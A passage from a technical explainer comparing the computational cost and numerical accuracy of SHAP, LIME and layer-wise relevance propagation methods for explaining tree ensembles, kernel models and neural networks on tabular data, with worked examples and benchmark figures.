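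By the same formula, TreeSHAP takes at most 1.7 million steps per row for the mortality model and at most 1.8 million for the kidney model, even though the kidney data have four times as many columns. It takes up to 54 million for the hospital model, mainly because that model's trees are deeper and can have 1,024 leaves each. These counts leave out constant factors, so they don't convert directly into seconds. In the 2018 paper, explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 columns took 0.08 seconds.

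### Faster versions

Most newer algorithms are designed to remove one of the two factors of D. The table gives the computation needed for one tree and S rows. Its first four entries follow the comparison in *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

| Algorithm | Work for S rows | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | SLD² | None |
| FastTreeSHAP v1 | SLD², with a smaller constant | None |
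| FastTreeSHAP v2 | SLD | L·2^D·D |
| Linear TreeSHAP | SLD | None that grows exponentially |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | SL × 8 | None that grows exponentially |
| QuadraSHAP | SL × half the number of different columns on a path | None that grows exponentially |

FastTreeSHAP v2 computes a table of results in advance for every combination of tests on a path. A path of depth 6 has 64 combinations, and one of depth 20 has about a million. Computing the table can save time when trees are shallow and there are many rows, but it soon becomes impossible as trees get deeper.

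The last two algorithms, both from 2026, replace the sum over coalitions with an area under a curve. Suppose each of the other columns is present with probability p. In the fever example, keeping fever raises the prediction by 20 + 20p on average, which is 20 if cough is never present and 40 if it always is. The Shapley value is the area under this line between p = 0 and p = 1, which is 30. For longer paths, the line becomes a polynomial, and a standard technique, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, finds its area from the heights at a few well-chosen points. The fever example needs only one point, p = 1/2, where the height is 30.

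Computing the exact answer takes about half as many points as there are different columns on the path. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses that number for trees. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) always uses eight points, which reached the limit of single-precision arithmetic in all its experiments.

Wettenstein and colleagues timed their method on 12 models made with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. It was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For 1,000 rows of a census table and 1,000 trees of depth 16, the time fell from 7.8 to 1.3 seconds. With ten trees of depth 6, it fell from 0.004 to 0.002 seconds, a difference too small to notice. XGBoost has since replaced TreeSHAP with this method. The SHAP library uses XGBoost's code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so its users get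 the faster version by updating XGBoost.

On a graphics processor, QuadraSHAP was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests. The exception was a 32-tree forest with 100 columns and 64 rows to explain at once. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the speed difference to how the programs use the hardware, since the underlying calculation is essentially the same. Most of the tests used a single tree, so they are a poor guide to speed on a boosted model with thousands of trees.

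### Errors in very deep trees

An algorithm that is exact in theory can still give wrong results on a computer, because computers round numbers. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with random forests that classify texts using 5,000 columns of word data. Four of the five forests had trees up to 100 levels deep, and the fifth, trained on IMDb film reviews, had trees up to 20 levels deep. A prediction's SHAP scores should add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, so any gap is a numerical error.

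| Algorithm | IMDb, depth 20: ms per row | SST-2, depth 100: ms per row | Size of the gap at depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 27.4 | 1,707 | About 10⁹ |
| FastTreeSHAP v1 | 18.4 | 1,621 | About 10⁹ |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 | No result in 300 seconds | 1,618 | About 10⁹ |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 6.76 | 87.4 | 10¹⁸⁶ to 10²⁷¹ |
| QuadraSHAP | 3.75 | 60.5 | At most 10⁻¹³ |

SST-2 is a set of sentences from film reviews. The last column covers all four deep forests. FastTreeSHAP v2 could not have computed 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in advance, so the software presumably switched to v1 for the deep trees, which would explain the nearly identical times.

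At depth 100, the scores from every method except QuadraSHAP are meaningless. Wettenstein and colleagues explain that the original TreeSHAP fails because it adds and subtracts very large terms that should almost cancel, so small rounding errors end up larger than the answer. In their test, it became unstable beyond depth 32.

Linear TreeSHAP has a different weakness. It has to invert a matrix that, according to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), becomes exponentially more sensitive to rounding as depth increases. Its errors can also appear in more ordinary models, such as a synthetic forest with ten columns and 10,000 leaves, where the gap was about 10.

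This problem does not affect the three medical models, whose trees are at most ten levels deep. Random forests are more at risk because their trees often grow much deeper than boosted trees. Adding up the scores and comparing the total with the prediction is a quick way to catch the problem.

### Different ways to remove a column

Even without rounding errors, TreeSHAP is exact only for a particular way of removing columns. The version described so far is path-dependent, meaning it fills in missing columns using the shares of training rows stored in the tree. Interventional TreeSHAP instead takes the missing values from background rows, as KernelSHAP does.

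The two can give different scores when columns are related. Suppose the training data have 100 patients, of whom 30 have both symptoms, 30 have only a fever, 10 have only a cough and 30 have neither. The risk score is again 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. A tree can test either symptom first and make exactly the same predictions. For a patient with both, the scores are:

| Method | Fever | Cough |
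|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever tested first | 24 | 32 |
| Path-dependent, cough tested first | 14 | 42 |
| Interventional | 20 | 36 |
| Conditional | 18 | 38 |

The conditional row averages over patients who match on the columns that were kept. If only cough is kept, 30 of the 40 patients with a cough also have a fever, so the conditional prediction is 80 × 30/40 = 60. The tree that tests fever first doesn't store that share, so the calculation uses the share of all patients who have a fever, 60 in 100, and gets 80 × 60/100 = 48. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem, because the calculation implicitly assumes that the column at a split is independent of the others.

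Path-dependent scores therefore depend partly on how the training algorithm happened to arrange the tree. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes them as an imperfect attempt at conditional values, whereas interventional scores depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. Path-dependent scores aren't a reliable estimate of interventional values either. In a simulation in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), they differed visibly from the interventional values when two columns had a correlation of only 0.3.

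Path-dependent TreeSHAP remains the more common version because it is fast and needs no background data. The interventional version's computation grows as TRL, where R is the number of background rows. With the 200 rows that Lundberg and colleagues used, explaining one prediction from the model with 500 trees and 64 leaves takes about 6.4 million steps, compared with 1.15 million for the path-dependent version.

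Explaining many rows against a large background takes longer still, because the SHAP library goes through every pair of explained and background rows. For 100,000 rows and 10,000 background rows, that is a billion pairs. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) avoids this by counting how many background rows share each pattern of test results in a tree, then reusing the counts for every row explained. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the approach to deeper trees. With this approach, the work grows with the number of explained rows plus the number of background rows, rather than with their product, so a large background is no longer a strong reason to choose the path-dependent version.

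### Marginal and conditional removal

Interventional TreeSHAP is a form of marginal removal, which ignores the kept values when drawing the missing ones. Conditional removal takes the kept values into account, and the two methods differ most when one column duplicates another.

Suppose a model's output is column A, which is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, and column B is a copy of A that the model never uses. For a row where both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal removal gives A the whole 0.5 and B nothing, because replacing B never changes the output. With conditional removal, knowing that B is 1 implies that A is 1, so whichever column is added first gets the full 0.5. Averaged over both orders, each column gets 0.25. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives B nothing because the trees never test it, even though the method is meant to approximate conditional values.

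Both marginal and conditional scores can be useful. Kidney specialists calculate a filtration rate, the eGFR, largely from the level of creatinine in the blood. If a model uses creatinine but not eGFR, marginal scores correctly show that changing the recorded eGFR would have no effect on the prediction, which is what a hospital needs to know when it checks the model for errors. Conditional scores would give eGFR some credit because it carries much of the same information as creatinine. That is misleading for someone debugging the model, but reasonable for someone studying which measurements indicate risk.

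As with the wheat grains, marginal removal can create unrealistic rows, such as a patient with a very high creatinine level and a healthy eGFR. Conditional removal avoids these combinations, but estimating the conditional averages takes a lot of computation in a table with many columns. Interventional TreeSHAP with a well-chosen background is usually better for checking what a model uses.

How features are removed also affects comparisons between methods. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classes KernelSHAP as interventional and the original TreeSHAP as conditional, according to how each estimates its values. If the two disagree about a patient, the cause may be this difference rather than sampling error. Lundberg and colleagues avoided this problem in their accuracy test on the kidney data by comparing KernelSHAP with the interventional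 version of TreeSHAP, using the same reference for both.

### The other methods on tree models

Grad-CAM can't explain a tree ensemble, which has neither feature maps nor useful gradients.

LRP passes the score back through layers of connected units, which a tree doesn't have. You could rewrite a tree as a network, with one unit for each threshold test and one for each leaf that becomes active when all the tests on its path succeed. But LRP would also need a rule for sharing credit among the tests, and the scores could depend on that rule and on the network's design. There is little reason to do this when TreeSHAP is available.

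LIME is still useful when the trees can't be accessed, as with the bank's vendor model. The bank could also train its own tree ensemble to imitate the vendor's predictions and run TreeSHAP on that. Wettenstein and colleagues cite several studies that take this approach. It is practical for explaining many applications, but the scores describe the imitation, so their accuracy depends on how closely it matches the vendor's model.

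LIME can also explain steps that come before the trees. The hospital model receives free-text notes as word counts, and TreeSHAP can score only those counts. LIME could remove a sentence from a note, recount the words, rerun the model, and score the sentence as a unit.

LIME can also be easier to read. The trees in the kidney model add up to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of end-stage disease, and TreeSHAP scores usually do too. A score of 0.7 about doubles the odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's other scores, so there is no simple exact way to convert the scores to probabilities. LIME can fit the probability directly and report only the five or six columns that matter most. KernelSHAP can also explain the probability, though, and its scores add up exactly.

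## Tables with many columns: the cost of estimating SHAP values

TreeSHAP works only on trees. For a neural network, a support vector machine or a vendor's model that returns only predictions, the usual way to get SHAP values is KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to the model's predictions for sampled coalitions. Its cost is roughly

coalitions × background rows × cost of one prediction × rows explained.

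The SHAP library samples 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default for M columns. The table applies that default with 100 background rows.

| Columns | All possible coalitions | Default coalitions | Default coalitions per column | Predictions per row explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,088 | 104 | 208,800 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2,248 | 22 | 224,800 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 4,048 | 4 | 404,800 |
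| 54,675 | Over 10¹⁶⁴⁵⁸ | 111,398 | 2 | 11,139,800 |

If one prediction takes 0.1 milliseconds, explaining a row takes 21 seconds with 20 columns and 40 seconds with 1,000. Explaining 10,000 rows with 1,000 columns takes 4.7 days. Listing every coalition would take almost three hours per row for 20 columns and is impossible for 1,000. The R package *kernelshap* lists all coalitions for up to eight columns and samples some of them when there are more. It uses 200 background rows by default, which doubles the figures in the table's last column for the same number of coalitions.

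### Why wider tables give noisier scores

KernelSHAP estimates a score for every column, but going from 20 columns to 1,000 only doubles the number of predictions. At 1,000 columns, it therefore has only four coalitions per score.

With 20 columns, 40 coalitions isolate a single column by keeping or removing only that column. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) explains that the SHAP library tries every coalition of a given size when the budget allows. It therefore tries all 40. With 1,000 columns, there are 2,000 such coalitions, and KernelSHAP's weights give them about 13% of the 4,048 draws, or 540, so the library never tries most of them. Many columns' scores are then estimated entirely from coalitions in which other columns change too, and the effects of those columns add noise to the scores.

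Sampling more coalitions reduces the noise, but slowly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that KernelSHAP's error is mostly random variation between runs, with little bias. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions, so halving it takes about four times as many.

The number of sampled coalitions also has to grow with the number of columns. Musco and Witter proved that Leverage SHAP, their variant of KernelSHAP, needs roughly n log n coalitions, up to a constant factor, for n columns. Their guarantee covers how close the regression comes to the best possible fit, which indirectly limits the error in the scores. From 20 to 1,000 columns, n log n grows about 115-fold, while the library's default number of coalitions less than doubles.

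On very wide tables, the default number of coalitions approaches two per column. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) tested that ratio on networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. With 256 inputs and 512 coalitions, KernelSHAP's regression was close to singular, so very different sets of scores fitted the data almost equally well. Its R² was too low to appear on the chart for three of the four equations. KernelSHAP matched the study's own method with 2,048 coalitions on one equation but needed 8,192 on another.

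The number of evaluations needed depends on more than the number of columns. On credit-related datasets, *SHAP@k* (2023) found that KernelSHAP needed between 6,883 and 221,114 evaluations to identify the top columns. A rule that stops sampling once the top columns are clear reduced this to between 5,593 and 27,632. For someone who needs only the main reasons for a prediction, such a rule makes more sense than a fixed number of evaluations.

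The SHAP library's default of keeping ten features can hide noise in the estimates. In a table with 1,000 columns, 990 get a score of exactly zero, and the other ten have to account for the whole difference from the average prediction. A zero then doesn't mean the model ignores the column. According to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation, setting `l1_reg` to 0 turns this selection off.

### Getting more from each coalition

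The SHAP library already samples coalitions in pairs, each made up of a coalition and its complement, which contains all the other columns. This helps when columns interact. If two columns together add 0.2 to a prediction beyond their separate effects, a single coalition's prediction includes either all of that 0.2 or none of it. A pair gives two estimates of the total score of the columns in the first coalition: the coalition's prediction minus the background prediction, and the full prediction minus the complement's prediction.

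The average of the two estimates includes the full 0.2 if the coalition contains both columns, 0.1 if it contains one, and none of it if it contains neither. A score of 0.1 for each column fits these averages exactly, and Shapley values also split the 0.2 this way. Interactions between two columns therefore cause no sampling error once there are enough pairs. *Shapley Values* (2025) proved this for models with no interactions among three or more columns. More generally, *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proved that for any model, paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a regression that includes a term for every pair of columns.

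However, both estimates in a pair are of the same sum of scores, so 4,048 coalitions give only 2,024 different equations. With two coalitions per column, there is only about one equation per score. If OperatorSHAP's comparison used pairs, that would explain why the regression was nearly singular.

KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions, while Leverage SHAP chooses each coalition size with equal probability and then picks a random coalition of that size. Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on average, with the biggest gains when the number of predictions was small relative to the number of columns. Leverage SHAP requires no extra predictions, but its scores are still estimates.

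PolySHAP can also add terms for three or more columns. A term for columns A, B and C applies only when all three are present, and the method later divides its coefficient equally among them. The regression needs more coalitions than terms. With every pair and triple included, it has 469 terms for 14 columns but 171,801 for 101 columns, which exceeds the 20,000 coalitions that Fumagalli and colleagues allowed. Adding triples improved accuracy most on tables with 8 to 30 columns. From 60 columns upwards, only a small fraction of the triples could be included within that limit, and the gains were modest. All the tabular tests used random forests, for which TreeSHAP could supply the correct values, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of model.

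### LIME on wide tables

LIME also has to estimate many coefficients from a limited number of altered copies. Unlike KernelSHAP, it relies on giving nearby copies more weight, which is a problem on a wide table because there are no nearby copies.

In each column, a copy has about a one-in-four chance of landing in the same quartile as the original row. With nine columns, most copies differ from the original in four to nine of them, and their weights range from 0.45 down to 0.17 under the 2016 formula and the default width. With 1,000 columns, about 95% of copies differ in 723 to 777 columns, and their weights range only from 0.28 to 0.25. Even the closest of 5,000 copies typically differs in about 700 columns, so the fit is hardly local.

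A narrower width doesn't solve this. At a width of 1, a copy with ten fewer changed columns than another gets 22,000 times the weight, so a handful of copies would determine the whole fit. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* notes that its guarantee of stable scores is hard to use in practice for widths below 1 once a table has more than ten columns.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, saw the effect in a credit-scoring model with 100 columns. The model predicted well, but LIME gave almost all the columns similarly low scores and couldn't separate the important ones from the rest. Limiting the explanation to fewer columns doesn't restore locality, because LIME calculates distances over all columns before it selects any. Visani and colleagues therefore leave it to the user to reduce the number of columns, usually before training, which changes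 the model and may make it less accurate.

The regression needs more copies than coefficients. With 1,000 columns, LIME's default of 5,000 copies provides five per column. With more than 5,000 columns, infinitely many formulas would fit the copies equally well, and the ridge penalty would determine which one LIME returns. If LIME first selects ten columns, the final regression has plenty of copies, but LIME still has to find those ten among thousands. To check the selection directly, Visani and colleagues propose running LIME several times and calculating the average share of selected columns that two runs have in common.

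### Exact values and bounds for networks

Deep SHAP quickly approximates SHAP values for a neural network with a backward pass. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, VeriSHAP, that aims for exact values instead. It divides the coalitions into groups and calculates bounds for each group, rather than evaluating every coalition.

Suppose adding income to a coalition always raises a network's output by between 0.1 and 0.5. The Shapley value of income must then lie in the same range. VeriSHAP then divides the coalitions according to whether they contain debt. Each group has half the total weight, so if the increase is between 0.3 and 0.5 with debt and between 0.1 and 0.2 without it, the Shapley value must lie between 0.2 and 0.35. Further splits narrow the range until the two limits meet or the range is narrow enough for the user.

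To find the limits for a group, VeriSHAP passes ranges of values through the network's layers instead of single numbers. If a group fixes s columns, with r of them present, its weight is 1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)], where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r columns from s. VeriSHAP therefore never has to list a group's members. If a column's effect is the same throughout a group, the algorithm can stop splitting that group.

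Boetius and colleagues used 100 background rows and explained the first ten test rows of each table. With 20 columns, listing all coalitions took 9 seconds, and VeriSHAP took 20 seconds. On larger tables, the listing program ran out of graphics memory, while VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 columns. For a table with 60 columns, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to compute the scores with a margin of error of ±10% of the network's output, but it couldn't reach ±1% within the 600-second limit.

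They also ran KernelSHAP 100 times on each table, using the largest samples that fitted into memory, to see the spread of its results.

| Data | KernelSHAP, 100 runs | VeriSHAP, exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 346 s | 25 s |
| Default | 123 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 351 s | 316 s |

A single run of KernelSHAP takes about one to four seconds. This is much faster than VeriSHAP, but KernelSHAP's output doesn't show how large its error is. Even with the largest samples, KernelSHAP was less accurate than VeriSHAP.

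VeriSHAP needs the network's weights, so it can't explain a vendor's model from predictions alone. Its running time is also hard to predict. It failed to find tight limits for three datasets with fewer than 60 columns. On the mushroom data, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a network with ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units.

### Explainers that learn the scores

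KernelSHAP runs a new estimation for every row. FastSHAP instead trains a second network to take a row and output its Shapley values in one forward pass. Training uses many rows and coalitions to reduce the same squared error that KernelSHAP minimises for each row separately. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) adapts this idea to score training examples instead of columns.

Training then accounts for almost all the model calls. OperatorSHAP, another learned explainer, needs nearly the same total number of calls however many inputs it explains. If training took 100 million predictions, a learned explainer for the table with 1,000 columns would need fewer predictions in total than KernelSHAP after about 250 rows. Training one to explain a single rejected loan application would be wasteful. The user also has to retrain the explainer whenever the model changes, and its explanations may be wrong for rows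 unlike those in its training data.

A model can also produce its own scores. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) introduced ViaSHAP, which predicts by adding up learned Shapley values. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, applied this approach to a model related to TabPFN. TabPFN is a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a new training table and the rows to predict, and returns predictions in a forward pass, without training on that table.

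Their version, ShapPFN, outputs a base value and one score per column, and their sum determines its prediction. During pretraining, the researchers replaced the values in random sets of columns with values from other rows. They penalised the model when its base value plus the scores of the unchanged columns didn't match its average prediction for the altered rows. This penalty raised the scores' agreement with KernelSHAP from an R² of 0.179 to 0.963.

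With 50 test rows and 150 background rows, KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds across 14 tables, while ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. Three slow tables account for most of KernelSHAP's average, but its median of about 114 seconds is still far longer than ShapPFN's average.

All 14 tables had at most 11 columns, because KernelSHAP was too slow to compare against on wider ones. On tables this small, KernelSHAP can cover every coalition, so close agreement with it is good evidence that the scores are right. The result can't show that ShapPFN would stay accurate with 1,000 columns, especially since ShapPFN was pretrained on tables with only two to five columns.

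ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a bank would have to replace its existing model to use it. Its average ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, was 0.848 over a larger set of tables, compared with 0.851 for a random forest and 0.872 for TabPFN version 2.

ExplainerPFN (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates SHAP values without querying the model, using only a table of inputs and the predictions already made for them. Two models can make identical predictions on the available rows and still use different columns, so no method can recover a particular model's Shapley values from that information. ExplainerPFN returns the values that are most likely given the synthetic tables it was trained on. In tests on real and synthetic tables, it did about as well as explainers that had 2 to 10 rows of SHAP values to learn from. It is meant for cases where the user can't query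 the model, so a bank that can send altered rows to its vendor's model should still do that.

### TabPFN as a tool and as the model to explain

TabPFN can help explain other models too. Conditional removal needs the average prediction for rows that match on the kept columns. One way to estimate this average is to train a separate regression for each coalition, with the kept columns as inputs and the original model's predictions as the target. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN for these regressions, so none of them needs training.

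On the Abalone data, with eight columns and 1,044 rows to explain, TabPFN took 4 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for the previous best method, and reduced a measure of error by 3.3%. The times aren't directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the older method on a CPU. A simpler method, projection pursuit regression, took under 4 minutes on a CPU and was almost as accurate as the 12-hour method. Projection pursuit regression had an advantage because the model being explained was of the same type, but much of the reported speed-up clearly comes from comparing TabPFN with the slower method.

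This approach doesn't solve the problem of tables with many columns. Olsen and Christensen listed every coalition for tables with at most 14 columns. Fourteen columns give 16,384 coalitions, and explaining 162 rows took about three days with TabPFN's default of eight forward passes per prediction. Using one pass per prediction cut this to about 11 hours with little loss of accuracy.

When TabPFN is the model being explained, it can run again without the missing columns instead of filling them in from background rows, which removes one factor from the formula for the computation required. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) found that this almost always gave more accurate Shapley values for the same amount of computation, in tests on three tables with six columns each.

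TabPFN normally processes the training table again for every batch of predictions, so it repeats the same work when an explanation needs predictions for thousands of altered rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version that stores and reuses this computation. With the shapiq library, this version explains one row in 1.08 seconds when the training table has 200,000 rows and 500 columns. Reuse makes explanations more than 120 times as fast on large datasets. The saving applies only to TabPFN, and it speeds up each prediction without reducing the number of coalitions needed for an accurate estimate.

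### Models with thousands of columns

Some models have a mathematical form that makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values even with thousands of columns. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel predicts from a row's similarity to each training row, and each similarity is a product of one factor per column. This product form lets Mohammadi and colleagues use the same area-under-a-curve method as for trees.

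They explained 50 rows from each of several synthetic datasets. On an ordinary processor, their method took 2 milliseconds per row with 50 columns and 0.3 seconds with 5,000. The earlier exact method for these models took 79 seconds with 1,000 columns and gave no result within 300 seconds with 2,000 or more. That earlier method had improved on sampling. In tests reported in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), it took about 2 seconds per row, while sampling methods took about 30 seconds with only 500 coalitions.

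For the kernel models, Mohammadi and colleagues give a missing column a factor of 1, as if the row matched every training row perfectly in that column. KernelSHAP fills in background values instead, so its scores can differ from theirs even without sampling error.

They also explained Cox models, which predict patients' risk over time, for five patients in each of two medical datasets. One, a gene-expression dataset, has 54,675 columns, and the other has 396,065. A Cox model multiplies one factor per column to get the relative risk, so it also has a suitable form. With the same 30 background rows, KernelSHAP's default would need 3.3 million predictions per patient for the smaller dataset. Its regression would also process a grid of 111,398 coalitions by 54,675 columns, or 6.1 billion entries. At this width, the regression adds substantial computation that the cost formula leaves out.

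These methods are a good choice if the model already has the form they require. They don't help with an ordinary neural network trained on the same genes.

### Grouping columns and explaining fewer rows

Combining columns into groups works with any model. With 1,000 columns in 20 groups, KernelSHAP estimates only 20 scores. The default number of predictions falls by about half, from 404,800 to 208,800 per row, and the number of coalitions per score rises from 4 to 104.

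Some groups of columns are obvious, such as 50 columns of zeros and ones that store a person's region. A single score for region is easier to read than 50, and Seldon's documentation describes combining encoded columns in this way. Grouping these columns also avoids altered rows that place one person in two regions. Genes could be grouped by biological function.

A group's score doesn't show which of its columns mattered, and it can differ from the sum of the columns' individual scores. Suppose a prediction rises by 0.3 only when columns A, B and C are all present. Scored separately, each column gets 0.1, so A and B total 0.2. If A and B form a group, the group and C split the 0.3 equally, so the group gets 0.15.

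The SHAP library can also cluster columns by correlation and still score each column. It then considers only coalitions consistent with the clusters, so it needs fewer coalitions and creates fewer unrealistic rows. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, and they depend on the clustering.

A random sample of rows is often enough to learn which columns matter across a whole dataset. Explaining 500 rows out of 100,000 cuts the computation by a factor of 200. A common summary is each column's average absolute score, and with 500 rows its standard error is about 4.5% of the standard deviation of those absolute scores. But a sample can miss rare cases. If a model treats 0.5% of applicants differently, a sample of 500 has about an 8% chance of containing none of them.

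Noise in the individual scores also affects this summary, and adding rows doesn't help, because positive and negative errors don't cancel in an average of absolute values as they would in an ordinary average. If a column has no effect and its estimated scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, its average absolute score will be about 0.008 however many rows the sample contains. Hundreds of irrelevant columns in a wide table can therefore appear to matter slightly. Explaining fewer rows with more coalitions each is usually better than spreading the same computation over all of them.

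## A neural network on fraud and churn tables: layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP can score every column of a table in a single backward pass, but it needs a model with layers, and its scores depend on how the table represents the data. *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Ullah, Rios and colleagues, 2020) compares LRP with LIME and SHAP on two public tables. One describes 7,043 telecom customers, of whom 1,869 left the company, or "churned". The other lists about 285,000 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. For each table, Ullah and colleagues trained one-dimensional convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the columns. A journal version, *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data Using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, followed in 2021.

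They reported that explaining one record on the processor of a MacBook Pro took 1–2 seconds with LRP, 22 seconds with LIME and 108 seconds with SHAP. At those speeds, explaining the 1,409 customers in the churn test set would take at most 47 minutes with LRP, almost 9 hours with LIME and 42 hours with SHAP.

### What the times can tell us

The gap is large but hard to apply to other projects, because Ullah and colleagues don't name the SHAP estimator. They describe SHAP as replacing a missing column with its average, which resembles KernelSHAP with a single background row. The churn table has 28 columns after encoding, so by default KernelSHAP would run the network on 2,104 altered rows with one background row, or 210,400 with 100 background rows. The 108 seconds could therefore mean 51 milliseconds per prediction or half a millisecond.

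The SHAP time also changed between papers. *XPlainIT*, by Mckeever, Ullah and Rios, describes a demonstration program for the same two tables and gives times of about 60 seconds for SHAP, over 20 for LIME and 2 for LRP.

Even the 1–2 seconds for LRP is surprisingly long for a network with three small convolutional layers, and much of it may be software overhead. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, found that as they added layers to fully connected networks, their R package took 10 to 15 times as long as two Python packages. They also note that the innvestigate package builds its computation graph during the first batch, so its first explanation takes longer than later ones. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that LRP can produce hundreds of explanations per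 second on a graphics processor.

Ullah and colleagues also wanted to show that LRP had found the right columns. LIME and SHAP both picked out four of LRP's eight highest-ranked columns on the churn table and five on the fraud table. The researchers then used the LRP scores to select 16 churn columns and trained new networks on those alone. The best one classified 85.5% of customers correctly, up from 82.6% for the best network with all 28 columns.

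This is weak evidence of faithfulness. The new network had more layers than the old one, and the researchers appear to have chosen the columns using explanations of test records, which can inflate the later accuracy. They didn't try 16 columns chosen by LIME, by SHAP or at random. Logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees all stayed within half a percentage point of their earlier accuracy, so the 12 discarded columns probably carried little extra information, but that doesn't show that the original network relied on the other 16.

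### Passing relevance back through one neuron

LRP normally starts from the output neuron's score before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. A neuron's relevance is its share of that score, and the relevance of an input that feeds several neurons is the sum of what it receives from each. If no relevance is lost between layers, the columns' relevance values add up to the output score. Bach and colleagues required this property, called conservation of relevance.

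The basic rule, also called LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. If input i has value xᵢ and reaches neuron j through weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is xᵢwᵢⱼ. The neuron's total before its activation function is zⱼ, the sum of these contributions plus a constant called the bias. The relevance of input i is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

For example, an output neuron might have inputs 2, 1 and 0, weights 1, −0.5 and 3, and no bias. The inputs contribute 2, −0.5 and 0, so the output is 1.5. The basic rule uses these contributions as the relevances, which therefore also add up to 1.5. The first input raised the output and the second lowered it. The third has the largest weight but zero relevance, because its value is 0.

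With a bias of 0.5, the output would be 2, but the inputs would keep the same scores and the remaining 0.5 would go to the bias. The columns' scores therefore often add up to less or more than the output. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes the relevance assigned to a bias as trapped, because a bias has no inputs to pass it on to.

The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 2 and −1.99, the total is 0.01, and the two inputs get 200 and −199 times the neuron's relevance. The ε rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small number with the same sign as the total. The added number absorbs some relevance, especially where the contributions are weak or contradictory.

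The γ rule comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* by Montavon, Binder and colleagues. It multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, so inputs that support the output get a larger share. The older αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives them shares of α and −β, where α − β = 1. As γ grows, the γ rule approaches the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions.

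Three other rules are available for the input layer. The flat rule gives every input an equal share of the relevance. The w² rule shares relevance among the inputs in proportion to their squared weights. The zᴮ rule measures each input from the lowest value in its permitted range if its weight is positive, and from the highest if its weight is negative. This table shows the results of all the rules for the same neuron, with a range of −3 to 3 for the zᴮ rule.

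| Rule | Input 2, weight 1 | Input 1, weight −0.5 | Input 0, weight 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 0 | 1.125 |
| γ = 1 | 1.71 | −0.21 | 0 | 1.5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| w² | 0.15 | 0.04 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| zᴮ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

An ε of 0.5 is large, to make its effect visible. The default in Koenen and Wright's package is 0.01.

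Users normally apply different rules to different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the ε rule for fully connected layers, the γ or αβ rule for the convolutional layers below them, and the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the very top of a network. They justify the basic, ε and γ rules for layers whose inputs are positive, as they are after a ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero. The first layer of a table network often receives negative numbers, which this justification doesn't cover. When an input is negative, the γ rule can do the opposite of what its users want, because a positive weight then produces a negative contribution, which the rule enlarges.

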